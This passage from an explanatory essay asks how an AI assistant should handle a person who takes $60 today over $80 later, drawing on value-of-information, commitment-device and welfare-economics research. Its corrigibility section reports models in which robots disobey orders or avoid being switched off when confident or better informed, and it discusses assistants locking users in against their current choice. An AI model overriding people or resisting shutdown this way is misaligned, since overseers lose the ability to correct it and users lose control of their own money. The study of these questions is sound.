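The table compares four people who all take $60 today rather than $80 in ten days. The doubter is the hazard learner with k = 0.1. The present-biased person trusts the payer and has a β of 0.5, which applies to anything more than about an hour away. The certainty seeker uses the weights described above and knows that the hazard rate is 1% a day. The fourth person trusts the payer but has an urgent bill. The predictions assume that nobody makes random errors and that risk does not weaken present bias.

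| Test | Doubter | Present-biased person | Certainty seeker | Person short of cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the chance that the $80 will arrive | 50% | Close to 100% | 90% | Close to 100% |
| Offer a gamble for $80 today at the stated chance | Values it the same as the promise | Values it more than the promise | Values it the same as the promise | Values it more than the promise |
| Let a coin toss decide whether either payment happens | Still chooses $60 | Still chooses $60 | Waits | Still chooses $60 |
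| Delay the $60 until this evening | Still chooses $60 | Waits | Waits, by a narrow margin | Still chooses $60, if the bill can wait until evening |
| Offer a new pair from a similar payer just after payday | Takes $60 | Takes $60 | Takes $60 | Waits |
| Offer a $60 loan for waiting, repayable in any case | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| Compare stories in which the money definitely arrives | Prefers $80 | Prefers $60 | Prefers $80 | Prefers $60 |
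| Repeat a dated pair on day 30 | Keeps the plan to wait | Takes $60 | Takes $60 | Takes $60 only if short of cash again |

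## Choosing an action while both explanations remain possible

An assistant will often have to act before it can run any of these tests. The person wants the $60 today, and the assistant may know only that the payer might fail to pay later or that the person could be present-biased. It can still compare how each action would turn out under each explanation.

### Complying or locking the person in

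Let p be the probability that the risk is real. In that case the payer has a 50% chance of paying, and the person knows it. Otherwise the payer is certain to pay, and the person takes the $60 because of a β of 0.5. If the assistant complies, the person gets $60 either way. If it locks the person into waiting, they get on average

80(1 − p) + 40p = 80 − 40p.

This is more than $60 only when p is below one half. If the risky payer were a fraud who never paid, p would have to be below a quarter.

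At even odds, both actions bring $60 on average. An assistant that learned the truth first would comply if the risk was real and lock the person in if it was not, which brings $70 on average, so learning the truth is worth $10. It is worth less to an assistant that is already fairly sure. The value is 20p dollars when p is below one half and 20(1 − p) dollars when p is above it, so at p = 5% it is $1.

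Here the assistant needs to know whether the payer is financially sound. It may be able to learn this from the payer's credit record, without working out anything about the person's mind.

The calculation counts the money a person receives and ignores their own discounting. On the day of the choice, the present-biased person values $80 in ten days at $40, so the lock costs them $20 by their own valuation. This example doesn't settle which measure an assistant should use. It also assumes that the lock costs nothing to set up, that nobody resents it or has a bill to pay, and that bias and real risk never occur together. If a present-biased person faces a risky payer, locking them in brings $40 on average, even though the assistant is right about the bias.

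### Offering a guarantee

The assistant can also offer to have the later payment guaranteed for a fee f, which comes out of the $80, and leave the choice to the person. Someone who accurately doubts the payer compares 80 − f with 60 and accepts any fee below $20. The present-biased person already trusts the payer, so they decline and take the $60. The average is

p(80 − f) + (1 − p) × 60 = 60 + p(20 − f).

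| Action | Risk is real | Payer is sound, person is present-biased | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | $60 | $60 | $60 |
| Lock in | $40 | $80 | $60 |
| Offer a guarantee for $5 | $75 | $60 | $67.50 |
| Learn the truth, then comply or lock in | $60 | $80 | $70 |

At even odds, the offer is better than both complying and locking in if the fee is below $20. With a $5 fee, locking in is better than the offer only if p is below about 36%.

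The person's answer also provides evidence about which explanation is correct, which their original choice of the $60 did not. If α is 0.1 per dollar and the fee is $5, accepting would raise the probability that the risk is real from 50% to 90%, and declining would lower it to 17%.

A fee below $20 would not cover an insurer's losses, however, because the insurer would pay out $40 on average for each risky payer, and only people who doubt their payer would buy the guarantee. The offer makes economic sense if the guarantee makes the payment itself safer. For example, the payer could deposit the $80 with a bank until day ten. An honest payer who has the money can do this cheaply, and a payer who refuses gives the person another reason to take the $60.

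Accepting does not show that the doubt is accurate, because a person whose doubt is mistaken would also accept and pay $5 for protection they did not need. Someone who gives too much weight to certainty would accept too.

A refusal can also mislead the assistant. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (2026) argues that a person's response to a proposal depends on what they can reliably evaluate, and that an assistant should infer this too. A doubter may know nothing about the guarantor. With a $5 fee, they will accept only if they think the guarantor is at least 60% likely to cover a default. An assistant that ignores this may mistake distrust of the guarantor for present bias.

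### When a question is worth its cost

Designers of computer assistants have long weighed questions against the trouble they cause. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) traces the idea to the computer scientist Eric Horvitz, whose principles included using dialogue to resolve key uncertainties while taking its cost into account. *Value of Information* (2026) turns this into a rule for language-model agents. The net value of a question is

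(expected value of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected value of the best action now) − (cost of asking).

The agent asks the question with the highest net value, or acts at once if no question has a positive net value. Suppose asking about the payer always reveals the truth, but takes time and causes annoyance that the person would pay $2 to avoid. The assistant should then ask only if p is between 10% and 90%.

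Less reliable answers are worth less. An answer that is right 80% of the time is worth $6 at p = 50%, before subtracting the cost of asking. At p = 10% it is worth nothing, because even if the person says the risk is real, p rises only to 31% and the assistant would still lock them in.

An assistant that only tries to reduce its uncertainty may ask questions whose answers wouldn't change its best response. For example, it might try to find out whether a person's β is 0.5 or 0.6, even though the person would take the $60 in either case.

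*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh et al., 2026) describes REVOIR, an assistant built on this principle. A language model lists what the user might want, simulates the answers to a possible question, and estimates how much better the assistant's next action would be after each answer. REVOIR asks the question only if the expected improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

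One test involved simulated cooking tasks for users with hidden preferences, such as a wish for non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users' preferences, it satisfied 56% to 59% of the hidden preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

In another test, with ambiguous factual questions, some users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. REVOIR then asked fewer questions and relied on the corrections, while the other methods asked more. Both tests used simulated users, so the results do not show how well real people would answer.

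A correction is less useful after the person has spent ten days waiting for money that never arrives. But the assistant can sometimes get information without taking up the person's time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers agents that share one person's attention across several tasks. Searching for missing information on one task leaves the person free to help with the others. Here, the assistant could look up the payer's record.

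People can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important factor in whether they wanted AI to draft a message. But urgency had little influence on their choices, which depended mainly on how much effort the writing would take. Systems based on what users said did worse than systems that ignored it. Asking someone why they want the $60 now may therefore reveal less than offering a guarantee, because accepting or refusing the offer is a choice with money at stake.

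### Help that does little harm if the explanation is wrong

Giving the person accurate information about the payer is a good first step. Someone who wrongly doubts the payer could then get $80 without a fee, while someone whose doubts are justified, or who is present-biased, would still get $60.

Zhu and colleagues simulated an assistant that helped users through a maze. An object near the start showed users which way to turn at the end, but some of them forgot what they had seen. The assistant could do nothing, take a small penalty to remind the user of the object, or take a larger penalty to suggest a move.

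The assistant learned to leave users with good memories alone, to give moderately forgetful users a mixture of reminders and suggestions, and to rely more on suggestions for those who would forget a reminder almost immediately. It had to infer each user's memory from their movements, and at first could not always tell a moderate problem from a more serious one. It did know where the goal was, but an assistant that does not know whether a payer is reliable has less reason to recommend waiting.

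Keeping actions reversible can also limit the harm. A person with present bias will cancel a lock if they can do so at once, but a short notice period might work. Suppose the assistant holds the $60 and releases it on request, but only in the evening. If the person's present bias applies only to immediate money, then once both payments are delayed they value the $60 at $30 and the $80 at $40, so they wait for the $80. Someone whose doubts about the $80 are accurate still asks for the $60. If the two explanations are equally likely, this arrangement yields $70 on average, the same as learning which explanation is true, and nobody pays a fee.

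The Nairobi experiment with evening payments supports this idea. But a notice period of a few hours would make almost no difference to a hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.1 per day, and it would hurt someone with a bill due at noon.

Mistakes of this kind matter more now that agents spend money for their users. Roberts (2026), in *AI agents are shopping like never before*, reports that Mastercard's head of product called the arrival of personal agents such as Meta's Muse a "turning point" for shopping by AI agents. OpenAI's rules for its models, which *SpecEval* (2025) reproduces, cite financial transactions as an example of actions that may be hard to reverse. Under these rules, a model should weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. If a question is trivial, the model may do better stating its assumption and letting the user correct it.

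An agent still needs to ask before it buys something, even if the purchase is recorded. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records what information each party to a transaction saw, which can help in a dispute. But according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), these records do not help if the agent buys something the user never approved.

A shopping agent can learn from a user's past choices or from their written instructions. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared the two in an experiment with real incentives where AI agents chose between lotteries on people's behalf. Agents that learned from past choices did better overall, although results varied widely between people. That is a reason to use past choices, but an agent could not tell from a habit of taking early payments whether the user doubted that later payments would arrive.

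Storing such a habit as a preference can also stop an assistant from raising the question. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 choices that depended on the user's values, and counted an answer as deciding for the user if it named an option without laying out the trade-off. With neutral information in memory, at most 3% of answers did this. After the researchers planted a preference there, the share rose to 95% for DeepSeek, 80% for Gemini and 38% for GLM, but stayed at 5% or less for two other models. The user does not see why the assistant made the choice, so they may not know there is anything to correct. An agent with a note that its user "prefers early payment" could keep taking $60 long after the user has come to trust the payer.

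### Why uncertainty is a reason to defer

An assistant that is unsure whether to lock someone in can ask for permission. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when this is worthwhile. In its model, a robot can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a human to let it proceed or switch it off. The action is worth U to the human, and switching off is worth 0. Only the human knows U.

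A rational human lets the robot proceed only if U is positive. Compared with the better of acting and switching off, waiting therefore gains

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

The benefit of waiting is never negative, and it is positive if the robot thinks U could be either above or below zero. Even a robot that is fairly confident in its plan benefits from waiting, because the human will stop it only when the plan is wrong.

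In the running example, the action is the lock, and complying corresponds to switching off. Compared with complying, the lock is worth +$20 if the payer is sound and −$20 if the risk is real. At even odds, asking a rational, well-informed person for permission is worth 0.5 × 20 − 0 = $10, the same as learning whether the risk is real. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human's decision gives the robot information about U.

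The result changes if the person makes mistakes. Suppose they give the right answer with probability r, whichever explanation is true. Asking for permission then helps only if r exceeds the assistant's confidence in its own best guess. If the assistant is 70% sure that the payer is sound, the person must be right more than 70% of the time. If it is certain, it does worse by deferring to anyone who ever makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the same result for their robot. They give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

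For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they derive

Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot proceed, π′ is its slope, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions respond to what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if the human overruled it at random.

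Present bias is especially awkward because the person's answer does not depend on U at all. With $60 within reach, a present-biased person refuses the lock even when the payer is sound, and an accurate doubter refuses it when the risk is real. If the assistant is 70% sure that the payer is sound, it expects the lock to bring $8 more than complying, and it expects to lose that $8 if it asks, because the person will refuse either way. In this model, then, an assistant has little reason to defer to people it believes to be biased, which is dangerous if it is wrong about the bias.

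Making the assistant less sure of itself only partly helps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies defers more but is less useful. Still, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that, when the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

Deference can fail even with a perfectly rational human if the AI knows things the human does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that the best policy may then be to avoid being switched off. For instance, an assistant might have seen the payer's accounts when the person has not. The natural solution is for the assistant to tell the person what it saw, but the paper also shows that limited communication can make an AI defer less.

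Asking for permission also takes up the person's time. *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, an online essay about this family of models, gives the example of a household robot that, before picking up each mug, asks whether it should switch itself off. The robot would be safe but almost useless.

### When the true explanation is missing

So far the assistant's hypotheses have included the true explanation. Suppose instead that it assumes every payer is sound. It starts out thinking the person is equally likely to be present-biased, with a β of 0.5, or patient but prone to random errors. In fact, the person correctly believes that each of three payers in a row has only a 50% chance of paying, and takes the $60 each time. With α at 0.1 per dollar, a present-biased person would have an 88% chance of taking each early payment, and a patient person would have a 12% chance. After three choices the assistant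 is 99.8% sure of present bias. It then locks the person into waiting for a fourth such payer, expecting them to get $80, but they get $40 on average.

If the assistant had started with accurate doubt as a third, equally likely explanation, it would have assigned nearly equal probabilities to doubt and bias after seeing the same choices. It would then have offered the guarantee.

A protest would not correct the overconfident assistant, because a present-biased person would protest too. In a similar example from a comment on *CIRL Corrigibility Is Fragile*, an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream may respond to a request for chocolate by deciding that the person is biased against admitting their plain tastes.

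Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this problem in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) with a simulated robot that takes orders from a human. The robot uses the orders to infer what the human wants, and may disobey an order that looks like a mistake. If its model is right and the human is not fully rational, the best such robot does better than one that always obeys.

The result can reverse if the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. The robot then disobeys more often than it should, and may do worse than if it always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of a more complex model. For an assistant that helps people with delayed payments, this means including distrust of the payer in the model even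 if most payers seem reliable.

They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulation) and checks whether it would have chosen the same actions, based on preferences inferred from each order alone. If it would often have chosen differently, its model is probably wrong, so it keeps obeying. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) takes a related approach, in which a robot becomes less confident if none of its hypotheses explains the human's behaviour well.

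Neither method would detect a problem in the $60 example, because present bias fits every choice well. The first default should alert the assistant, but only if its model allows that a payer might default.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives another case in which the test fails. Suppose a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and always performs the bad one. It will appear to predict the human's orders perfectly and so pass the test. An assistant could make a similar mistake if it recorded the amount and date of each payment but not whether anyone had guaranteed it.

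In Carey's main example, there is a 10% chance that a programming mistake has given the system the wrong reward function, and in half of those cases the system takes an action worth -50 to the human. This 5% chance lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the system's maximum gain of 2. Letting the human order a shutdown does not help, because the faulty system is confident in its plan and ignores the order.

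If the programmers instead hard-code the system to obey a shutdown order, the human can get an expected value of 0.9. This works only if the system cannot avoid the situations in which the order takes effect. Carey therefore argues for a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system is wrong.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi proposes ranking an AI's objectives instead of adding them together. Deferring to humans, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth and having a low impact all rank above the task, so a high expected reward from the task cannot outweigh them.

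Even an assistant that considers the right explanation possible can be too confident in the wrong one for the person to correct. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot that helps a human build one of two shapes from blocks. Placing a block at the side is the only good next move for the first shape, but one of two good moves for the second. If the human wants the first shape and the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the second, it will build the wrong one whatever the human does next. The human's best move also makes sense for the second shape, so it doesn't shift the robot's belief enough.

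Their solution has the robot assume that the human may choose a move to inform it. The robot can then learn the goal from a single move, even when that move suits both shapes. People who take the $60 could send a similar signal by asking whether anyone will guarantee the $80, since someone who trusted the payer would have little reason to ask.

For the $60 choice, Carey's separate module could be a rule that the assistant always releases the money by the evening if the person asks for it, however sure it is that they are present-biased. The rule would limit the damage if the assistant had not considered the right explanation, because a person who correctly doubted that the $80 would arrive would get $60 instead of an even chance of $80. It would cost a present-biased person $20 if they still wanted the early payment after the delay.

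## Whose judgement an assistant should serve

Saying that a present-biased person loses $20 by taking the early payment favours their preference for waiting over their preference for the earlier money. In the dated pair, a trusting person with a β of 0.5 plans on day 0 to wait for the $80, then prefers the $60 on day 30, although they have learned nothing in between. An assistant that knows all this still has to decide which preference to act on. It doesn't face this choice with an accurate doubter, who changes their ranking of two dated payments only when there is news.

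Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, describe two opposing arguments. One is that a person's earlier choice is the better guide, because distance from the reward protects that choice from lapses of self-control. The other is that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them, and judge it too abstractly in advance. Choices alone cannot show which argument is right.

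Asking the person which of their choices to respect doesn't help much. If the assistant asks before day 30, the person answers from the same distance as when they made the original plan, so the answer can't show whether distance improves judgement. If it asks on day 30, the person will probably say that the $60 is the right choice.

### The long-run view

Much of behavioural economics treats the plan a person makes in advance as their interest. In the beta-delta model this means keeping δ and dropping β, so the $80 counts as $80 and the assistant should help the person wait. *Neural Evidence and Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2025) describes a version where people have a long-run and a short-run utility. An economist may count only the long-run utility, treat episodes dominated by the short-run one as mistakes, and score each intervention by how people actually behave under it. A lecture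 on patience that leaves the choice unchanged would then score nothing, while a lock that makes the person wait would score $20.

One argument for this standard is that preferences over time ought to be consistent. But consistency doesn't favour the earlier choice, since a person who planned all along to take the $60 would be consistent too.

In *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Naik and Reck (2024) give an argument that doesn't depend on present bias being a mistake. They treat the person on each date as someone with a separate claim. On each date, the person gives full weight to what arrives that day and a weight of β to everything earlier or later. With δ = 1, the running example has the following values.

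| Date of the judgement | $60 today | $80 in ten days |
|---|---|---|
| Today | $60 | $40 |
| Day ten | $30 | $80 |
| Any other day | $30 | $40 |

If every date counts equally, each payment gets the extra weight once and the bias cancels. The first two rows add up to $90 and $120, the same ratio as $60 to $80. Naik and Reck prove that this holds generally if β stays the same throughout life. If someone is present-biased only when young, the planner has to decide how much the young person's extra enjoyment matters.

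The second row is the weak point, because there the person on day ten cares about money they could have had ten days earlier. They can no longer choose it, so no choice can reveal how much they care. Naik and Reck admit that the idea is "philosophically confusing". Equal weighting is also a moral judgement. If only the views from today and day ten counted, and today's had more than about 71% of the weight, the $60 would be the better choice.

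### Authority for the present chooser

The assistant could instead comply with whoever is choosing now. There is good reason to, because the person on day 30 may know about a bill or an illness that they could not foresee on day 0, and it is their life. Sunstein writes in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people who favour nudges (gentle steering that leaves every option open) think someone who rejects a nudge may well have good reasons. He adds that they might still support mandates or bans if the evidence of harm is very strong. Coercive paternalists such as the philosopher Sarah Conly put more weight on how often people make mistakes.

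The argument from new information supports the later choice only when the person has learned something new. If only the date has changed by day 30, they know no more about the payments than when they made the plan.

The problem is harder because the person on day 0 was also choosing in their own present. Suppose they ask the assistant for a lock on day 0, then on day 30 ask it to open the lock. An assistant that always obeys would build the lock and then open it, so the lock would be useless. Refusing to build any locks would also favour the person on day 30, by giving them the final say.

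### Counting only choices that do not conflict

Bernheim and Rangel propose to respect a person's choices where those choices agree, and to accept that there is no answer where they conflict. Under their criterion, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They call the date of a choice an ancillary condition, meaning that it may affect what people choose but not how good the options are for them.

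If an assistant considers only today's offer and the choices the person could make from today on, the criterion favours the $60, because the person always takes it. If it also counts what the person would have chosen a month ago, the choices conflict and the criterion favours neither payment. For single decisions on day 0 and day 30 of the dated pair, waiting would be better only if the later payment were above $120, and worse only if it were below $60.

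The range without an answer grows if a decision happens in stages. Suppose a sophisticated person with a β of 0.5 is due a large sum in ten days and can exchange it for a smaller one on any day before then. On day nine they would accept anything above half the sum. Knowing this, on day eight they would accept anything above a quarter. By the same reasoning, they would accept anything above 1/1,024 of it today, so the right series of offers could lead them to take $60 today instead of $61,000 in ten days.

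Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in the beta-delta model, a delayed reward is better than an immediate one only if it is worth more after a discount of βδ for every period of delay. With daily periods and a β of 0.95, the later payment would still have to be about $100. They acknowledge that the criterion may then be useful only over short horizons, for problems such as brief procrastination but not retirement.

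To get more answers, Bernheim and Rangel suggest ignoring choices in which the person misunderstood the options. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look the wrong way before crossing the road, which doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. The same reasoning lets an assistant set aside a choice based on mistaken doubt, but not every false belief qualifies, because Bernheim and Rangel define a person's options relative to the information that person has. Suppose someone distrusts an honest debtor because five of the last ten debtors never paid. They have understood that information correctly, so their choice still counts. An assistant could set the choice aside if the distrust came from a horoscope, because the person would then have misunderstood the information they had.

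Present bias is harder to treat as a misunderstanding. Bernheim and Rangel argue that in addiction, drug-related cues disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward, which makes choices near those cues suspect. But a person who takes $60 now instead of $80 later usually knows what they are giving up. To treat that choice as a misunderstanding, an assistant would need evidence that the nearness of the money distorts what the person expects, and not just what they want.

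They also suggest ignoring decisions made in stages and keeping only those that settle a whole plan at once. For someone spreading a budget over time, the best plan is then the one that person prefers at the first moment, which is close to the long-run view if the first period is short. But this result depends on nobody being able to choose past spending. Two plans that differ in first-period spending are open to choice only in that period, so no later choice can conflict with the one made then.

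The dated pair shows how easily a tiny payment can change the criterion's result. On day 30 the person can still choose between the two payments, so the conflict remains. If waiting also required them to pay one cent on day 0, only the day-0 choice would cover both complete plans, and the criterion would favour waiting, even though one cent is a poor reason to side with the earlier view.

### Weighing the cost of each mistake

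A planner who cannot tell which standard is right can still compare what happens if each one is wrong. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, do this for pension plans. Many employees keep whatever contribution rate their employer sets as the default, as if changing it took a lot of effort. All of that apparent effort is real if they are rationally avoiding it, part of it is real if they overestimate it, and none of it is real if it never occurs to them to choose.

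The best policy depends on how much of the apparent cost is real. The employer should get everyone to make an active choice if little of it is real, but set a default that few people want to leave if most of it is. At the firm in the study, the best policy switched when 8% of the apparent cost was real, or about $160 for the median employee. The employer therefore only needs to know whether the real share is above or below 8%.

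The same method works for the $60 choice. The present-biased person acts as if waiting reduced the value of the $80 by $40. If a share π of that reduction should count, waiting is worth

80 − 40π,

which is more than $60 when π is below one half. The formula is the same as for an assistant unsure whether the payer is sound, but here no credit record can supply the missing number. Goldin and Reck doubt that any convincing experiment could measure the share of the cost that is real.

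Bernheim and Mueller Gastell find that simple rules based on minimising opt-outs are close to optimal when the designer and the choosers agree on an activity's value. When an assistant is deciding whether to override a present-biased person, the two do not agree on that value.

Naik and Reck consider cautious planners, who dislike options whose value depends heavily on which view is right. Taking the $60 is worth $60 on both the present chooser's view and the long-run view, while waiting is worth $40 on the first and $80 on the second. If the two views are equally likely to be right, both options average $60, so a cautious planner would comply. A planner who looks only at the worst case would also comply.

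In the table of dates, however, a planner who looks at the worst case would make the opposite choice and wait, because the worst value of the $60 is $30 and the worst value of waiting is $40. The difference comes entirely from the units. The table halves the value of any payment that is not immediate, while the comparison in the previous paragraph counts the long-run view at full value. Naik and Reck prove that a worst-case planner in their model adopts the long-run view, but concede that this result may be an artefact of how the model compares satisfaction between dates.

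They also assume that the person has a true preference, even if nobody can discover it. Some psychologists think people construct their preferences as they choose. If so, there may be no fact about whether the person really wants the $60, and the weights reflect only the planner's values.

### Help that should cost the unbiased little

In *Regulation for Conservatives*, Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003) propose a way to help people without first resolving this dispute. Their principle of asymmetric paternalism favours policies that greatly benefit people who make mistakes and do little or no harm to fully rational people. They apply it to retirement savings, consumer protection and family law.

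A lock on the $80 makes no difference to an unbiased person who trusts the payer, since they would have waited anyway. But it costs an unbiased person who rightly doubts the payer $20 on average, as much as it gains for the present-biased person. A savings plan that employees can't leave early has the same problem. If the employer runs the plan and may go bankrupt, the employees who most want their money out may be the best informed.

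A softer policy does not automatically solve this. Suppose waiting is the default and opting out takes $5 worth of effort. The doubter and the present-biased person both value the $80 at $40, so both opt out and lose $5. If opting out takes more than $20 worth of effort, both wait, and the biased person gains as much as the doubter loses. No level of effort makes only the biased person wait, because both respond to it in the same way.

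The economist Edward Glaeser makes a broader objection to soft paternalism. He argues that discouraging an activity works like a psychological tax that raises no revenue, and that it is harder to monitor than a real tax or a ban. An assistant that praised patience whenever someone asked for early payment would impose such a tax on people with good reasons for asking.

The principle can still hold when impatience is justified, if the help also suits people who distrust the payer. An example is the interest-free $60 loan for anyone who agrees to wait, which must be repaid even if the payer defaults. Someone who rightly doubts the payer refuses the loan and takes the $60 as before, while a present-biased person accepts it and ends up with $80. The person approves both at the moment of choice and a month earlier, so the assistant doesn't have to favour either judgement.

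The loan is dangerous for a person who wrongly trusts the payer. They would get $60 today and owe $60 on day ten, with only an even chance of receiving the $80. That leaves them with $40 on average, so the assistant should check the payer before it offers the loan.

### Why people accept or refuse a commitment

In a commitment contract, people restrict their own later options or agree to a penalty for breaking a plan. A sophisticated present-biased person has a reason to want one. On day 0 of the dated pair, they value the $80 at $40 and the $60 at $30, but they know that they will take the $60 if they can. They would therefore pay up to $10 immediately to lock in the $80, while a naive person would pay nothing.

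Someone who worries about risk has a reason to refuse even a free lock. Suppose there is a 20% chance that, by day 30, the payer will show signs of trouble that mean the $80 has only a 25% chance of arriving. Otherwise the $80 is safe.

| Arrangement | Person without present bias | Sophisticated person with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | $76 | $60 |
| Lock that never opens | $68 | $68 |
| Lock that opens if the payer is in trouble | $76 | $76 |

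These are average amounts received. The person without present bias waits unless there is bad news, so the ordinary lock only stops them from taking the $60 when there is. The present-biased person would take the $60 whatever the news, so even the rigid lock helps them. If the chance of bad news were above one in three, the rigid lock would leave them worse off too. An assistant shouldn't conclude that a person has no present bias because they refuse a lock.

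The third arrangement protects both people, but only from trouble that the lock's designer has anticipated and can detect. It also requires an honest person or company to hold the money, because a penalty deposit or a locked account is itself a promise of later payment.

### What a gym experiment shows about take-up

Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested whether the people who accept commitment contracts are the ones who need them. They asked 1,248 members of a gym in the midwestern United States to make a series of choices online, and tracked their visits for four weeks. Some choices were between $80 unconditionally and $80 only if the member visited at least 8, 12 or 16 times. The conditional payment has no financial advantage, so members should choose it only to push themselves to go.

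Many gym members accepted payment on condition that they went a minimum number of times, and those whom the researchers randomly assigned the 12-visit condition went 3.51 more times as a result. But the researchers also offered $80 on condition that members went fewer than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% of participants accepted, though few people who join a gym want help staying away from it.

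| Contract | Chose the condition of at least this many visits | Estimated average loss to those who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 8 visits | 64% | $7.91 |
| 12 visits | 49% | $18.69 |
| 16 visits | 32% | $10.51 |

About half of the people who accepted a contract to go to the gym more often also accepted one to go less often. Carrera and colleagues ruled out that people had simply confused the two contracts, and they attribute much of the overlap to errors in judging what the contracts were worth.

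The study separately measured how much members wanted to change their own behaviour. A time-consistent member who expects to make eight visits should value an extra dollar per visit at about $8. If they would pay more than that for the incentive, they must also value being pushed to go. On average, members valued this push at $1.78 to $3.00 per additional visit, which means many of them knew they had a problem. But this measure was unrelated to who accepted the contracts.

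Some gym members first saw their own attendance records and learned that people there tend to overestimate how often they will go. This made them more aware of their present bias and less willing to accept contracts for more visits. In the researchers' model, people who understand themselves better are more likely to foresee missing the target and losing the $80.

The estimated losses in the table arose mainly because many people missed their target and forfeited the money, while others put off going and then crowded their visits into the last days. A subsidy for each visit produced larger benefits for the same increase in attendance, and Carrera and colleagues put the best subsidy at $7.54.

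These estimates also depend on a standard of welfare. The researchers estimate an average β of 0.55 and treat the effect of present bias as harm that people do to themselves. Someone who deferred to a person's judgement at the moment of choice would not count a skipped workout as a loss, but would still count the forfeited $80 as one.

Other experiments also show that accepting a commitment is a noisy signal of present bias. In *Some Middle School Students Want Behavior Commitment Devices*, 36.2% of students enrolled when they had to opt in, and 52.9% did when enrolment was the default. A default can't change whether a student is present-biased, so some of the difference must come from inertia or a wish to comply. *Conquering the inner couch potato* found that participants' decisions to commit were more consistent with a wish to boost their motivation than with a fear of weak willpower.

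People also choose commitments that don't suit them. In the field experiment described in *When Commitment Fails*, people on low incomes could open a savings account with a plan and a penalty that they set themselves. Average savings rose a lot, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties too small to keep them to the plan.

An assistant would learn little about whether a person is present-biased from seeing them accept a contract. Suppose 60% of present-biased people accept a contract and 50% of other people do. If the assistant starts at even odds, an acceptance raises the probability of present bias only to 55%.

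### Systems that record only one of the choices

A recommender system that learns only from clicks defers to what users choose in the moment, because its data contain nothing about what they had planned to do. An assistant that follows standing instructions can hold users to an earlier plan even when they have good reason to change it. If a user asks it on Sunday to block videos after eleven at night, then asks for a video at midnight on Monday, the assistant cannot tell from the earlier instruction whether something has changed. It could ask on Sunday which reasons would justify an exception, such as being up with a sick child, and then enforce the plan while allowing for those reasons.

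*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) suggests that a system can also help by withholding some suggestions. It tested recommenders on simulated people with five different ways of making decisions. A standard recommender left one group, the "utility agents", worse off on average than no recommender at all. Versions that could withhold a suggestion, for example when following it might cause the user too much regret, had a positive effect across the groups. An ideal recommender with full knowledge helped everyone, but it raised average utility by 0.263 for the group that gained most and only 0.091 for the utility agents.

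The simulation concerned different kinds of decision-maker, not people whose immediate and considered choices conflict. The researchers also knew each simulated person's utility, so they could measure who was better off. Designers of a real recommender would first have to decide whether the click or the earlier plan is the better measure.

With many users, an assistant could look at what better-informed people choose. Naik and Reck describe research that uses experts' choices as a guide to what others would want without their biases. This approach assumes the experts are unbiased and their expertise is unrelated to their tastes. For the $60 choice, the assistant could check what people who have seen the payer's accounts do. If they take the early payment far more often from this payer than from others, doubts about the payer are probably justified. If they wait, the payer is probably reliable,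 but the assistant still doesn't know how much a present-biased person's wish for $60 today should count.
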